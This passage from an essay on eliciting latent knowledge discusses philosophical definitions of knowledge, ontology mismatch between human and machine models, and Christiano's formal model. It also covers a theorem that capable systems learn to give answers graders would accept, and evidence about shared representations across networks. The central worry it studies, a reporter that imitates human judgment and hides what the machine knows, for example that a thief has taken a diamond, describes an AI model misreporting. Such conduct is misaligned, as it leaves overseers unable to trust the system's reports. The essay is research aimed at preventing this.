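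This resembles reliabilism but also requires the system to use its information, which Flint found missing from mere correlation. It fits the vault case well. The predictor predicts the right video because something inside it registers the thief's picture, and without the picture it would have predicted an empty pedestal. The list does not require the machine to have reasons it can reflect on.

*ELK Thought Dump*, an essay on the same problem, tries Robert Nozick's definition of knowledge instead. Under this definition, someone knows a truth if she believes it, would not believe it if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. Suppose the predictor sees someone push the first domino in a row and predicts that the last will fall. If someone had reached in to hold up the last domino, the predictor would still have expected it to fall, so on one reading of Nozick it does not know that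 the domino will fall. The essay therefore replaces "would" with conditional probability and asks how closely the reporter's statements correlate with the facts. This solves the domino problem, but a human simulator would also score very well as long as nobody tampered with the camera.

All these tests assume that something in the machine corresponds to the diamond. But the machine's categories may not line up with ours, a problem Christiano and colleagues call an "ontology mismatch". An ontology is the set of objects, properties and categories in which a mind represents the world. In their simplest example, the predictor has no entry for the diamond's location but records what is at every point in space, so a translator could find the diamond by searching all the points. They expect real mismatches to be much messier.

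They also discuss a machine that represents a room as constantly changing fields. If someone asks whether a chair is the one she sat on a minute ago, and it is, the machine should say yes, even if it has no category for chairs. But if someone has secretly swapped the chair for an identical one, the machine would be wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. This is a sensible standard. The machine does not need our concept of a chair, but its answer has to distinguish a chair that looks the same because nothing has happened to it from one that looks the same because it is an identical replacement.

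The standard is harder to apply when our own concepts are mistaken. In one example, people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu ask a machine that understands viruses whether there was miasma at a party where ten guests caught flu. Christiano and colleagues think it should intuitively say yes, because something real caused the pattern that people explain by miasma. But if "miasma" means bad air, this answer is false, even though the machine knows what happened. The answer is true only if the word refers to whatever causes the disease, as it might on Kripke and Putnam's theory of reference. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside and consider only questions with a clear answer for anyone who understood what was happening.

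### Two models of the same video

Paul Christiano also stated the problem mathematically. A person's model of the world has a set S of possible histories, a probability P for each, and a function O that gives the video each history would produce. The machine's model has its own histories S′, probabilities P′ and function O′. The two models share only the set of possible videos.

After seeing a video ω, an ideal person would answer a question from the probabilities

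P(s | O(s) = ω),

where s is a history in S. The answer we want from the machine starts from P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω), where s′ is a history in S′. It then uses a map c from S′ to S to turn the machine's histories into ours. The human simulator needs no such map, since it uses the machine's model only to predict the video and then reasons as the person would.

In the example below, the numbers are invented, and the machine has also foreseen a thief's visit. The table already describes the histories in human terms.

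| What happened | Person's probability before the video | Machine's probability before the video | Does the camera show a diamond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is still there | 0.980 | 0.04 | Yes |
| It has gone, and a picture hides this | 0.001 | 0.95 | Yes |
| It has gone, and the pedestal looks empty | 0.019 | 0.01 | No |

If the camera shows a diamond, the last row is ruled out. The person's probability that the diamond is there becomes 0.980/0.981, or about 0.999, and the machine's becomes 0.04/0.99, or about 0.04. The direct translator reports the machine's probability, and the human simulator reports the person's.

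The example assumes that the map c is given, but sometimes several maps fit equally well. Suppose a person thinks of dough as separate lumps, while the machine records how much dough there is at every point. Under one map, two lumps count as joined if the bridge between them is more than a millimetre thick; under another, it must be more than a centimetre thick. In every case that people have labelled, the lumps were either clearly apart or joined by a very thick bridge, so both maps fit all the labels. Now suppose the machine predicts that two lumps in a closed bag will have a bridge five millimetres thick. The first map counts one lump and the second counts two. Even if the machine knows where all the dough is, the question of how many lumps there are has no fixed answer, because the person's concept never settled such cases.

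A map can also lose information. If the machine tracks bacteria and the person has no concept of them, c has to leave them out, and their effects look like chance in the person's model. Christiano came to think this was probably less dangerous than it seemed, because events we cannot understand matter to us mainly through consequences we can understand. Still, perfect answers to every human question could leave out much of what the machine knows.

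### Translations that make every answer true

An honest translator might still match the machine's states to the wrong human concepts. If people train it only on the answers they expect, it can end up with any reading of those states that makes the answers true. It might label as "diamond" a pattern that is unrelated to diamonds but happened to fit the training cases.

There are usually far too many such readings. Suppose the machine has just ten relevant internal switches, each on or off, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. A reading of "the diamond is there" assigns yes or no to each state. Even if people have labelled 100 states, 924 remain open, so 2⁹²⁴ readings fit every label. For any unlabelled state, exactly half of these readings assign yes.

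Hilary Putnam similarly argued that almost any consistent theory comes out true if we are free to decide what its words refer to. David Lewis replied that some things are more natural candidates for reference than others, which counts against bizarre readings. Engineers can apply this idea by preferring simple readings, but the human simulator may also be simple.

Unlike Quine's linguist, researchers can look inside the machine and change it. If they alter the supposed diamond state and the predicted video changes as it would if someone had removed a diamond, they have good evidence that the machine uses this state to track the diamond. They could also watch when the state first appears during training and what it responds to then. History seems to matter to reference in human languages too, since "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846.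 Such evidence would rule out most of the 2⁹²⁴ readings, though perhaps not Quine's oddest ones, because any change that removes a diamond also removes its undetached parts.

### A theorem that assumes shared categories

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One diagram represents the real environment and another the machine's beliefs about it. In the paper's weather example, the machine sees measurements of temperature, rain and wind, and people ask it whether the sun was shining, which neither they nor the machine observed.

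They define an honest answer as the machine's best guess. If Y is the thing in question, the answer y is honest when

P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = y* | observations) for every other answer y*,

where P_A stands for the machine's own probabilities. Under this definition, a machine that gives sun a probability of 0.4, cloud 0.35 and rain 0.25 is honest if it answers "sun", even though it thinks that sun is more likely wrong than right. A best guess of this kind is less than belief in the usual sense, and much less than knowledge.

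Friedl and colleagues prove that if the people or programs grading the answers make mistakes that a machine can learn to predict, every fully capable machine will learn to give the answers the graders would mark as right. They also prove that if the graders make no mistakes during training but would make one in some other situation, a method that depends only on the machine's performance cannot guarantee an honest machine. This second result does not show that training will produce a dishonest machine, and it does not rule out methods that examine the machine's internal workings.

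The proof assumes that the two diagrams contain the same variables and that every question names one of them. The machine therefore has the category of sunshine, even if it is wrong about whether the sun was shining. Friedl and colleagues say they set ontology mismatch aside, and they ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in one's own model. So the impossibility arises even between minds with the same categories, and a mismatch of categories would be an additional problem.

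### Whether different minds arrive at the same categories

These problems would be less serious if capable minds tended to develop the same categories. The AI researcher John Wentworth calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone across the room can predict almost everything that matters about it from a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth argues that many other things can be summarised in this way, and that any mind with limited memory will find many of the same summaries.

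In 2025, Wentworth and David Lorell proved a version of this for two agents that make the same predictions but may explain them by different hidden variables. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of what they observe. Suppose one agent has a category L whose value anyone could work out from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Suppose the other agent has a variable M that accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so that they are independent once M is given. For any value l of L, observing L = l through X₁ and observing it through X₂ are then independent events given M. But they are also the same event, so

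P(L = l | M) = P(L = l | M)².

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. M therefore determines L, and the second agent's model already contains the first agent's category.

For example, take a bent coin and two very long series of tosses. Either series reveals almost exactly how often the coin lands heads, and once we know that, neither series helps to predict the other. An agent that accounts for the connection between the two series must therefore have something equivalent to the coin's bias. (Wentworth and Lorell show that the result also holds approximately when the conditions do.)

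The theorem guarantees a translation for facts that leave clear traces in several places, and people can usually check those for themselves. It is less useful for the diamond, because if a thief can fool every sensor, nobody can tell from the observations whether the diamond is still there. In that case, the theorem does not guarantee that the machine has a matching category.

Experiments on real networks give mixed evidence. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that capable networks are converging on a shared representation of reality. Using about a thousand captioned pictures, they compared which pictures were close together in a vision network with which captions were close together in a language model. The overlap was greater for more capable language models. The highest score was about 0.16, well above the 0.01 or so expected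 by chance but far below 1, which would mean that every item had the same ten nearest neighbours in both networks.

Stronger support came in 2025 from Rishi Jha and colleagues, who built a translator between text-processing networks without showing it any text encoded by both. It learned from the overall pattern of each network's codes, like someone learning to translate between two languages without a dictionary or an interpreter. In the best cases, its translations had a similarity of 0.92 to the correct codes, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. This is impressive evidence of shared structure, but the networks had all learned from human writing, so some of that structure may come from us rather than from the world.

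In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that common measures of similarity between networks tend to give larger networks higher scores even when there is no real similarity. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the networks' overall structure disappeared. The networks still tended to place the same items close together. Two networks may therefore both put beagles near terriers without arranging animals, vehicles and furniture in the same overall way.

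Comparisons with people are also mixed. Changde Du and colleagues (2025) asked a language model and a model that also handles images to pick the odd one out from sets of three objects. They extracted 66 dimensions from 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects, and many matched familiar categories such as animals and food. Florian Mahner and colleagues (2025) compared people with an image-recognition network in a similar task and found that people relied mostly on what kind of thing an object was, while the network relied more on how it looked. Learning from human language may therefore explain part of the agreement in the first study.

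Present evidence suggests that networks trained on similar material group things in many of the same broad ways, but do not share a single complete ontology. A system that arrived at our categories without ever encountering human language or pictures chosen by humans would be more informative. It would be some evidence that our categories mark real divisions in nature, as Kornblith thinks natural kinds do, and a reason to expect aliens to share some of them.

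Even complete agreement about categories would not amount to shared knowledge. Networks that learn from the same books may also learn the same errors, just as generations of doctors shared the category of miasma. Two mushroom pickers who sort mushrooms into exactly the same species may disagree about whether one species is safe to eat, and then at most one picker knows. Two minds can also know about the same thing through different categories. A picker who sorts by smell and another who sorts by gill colour may both know which mushrooms are poisonous.
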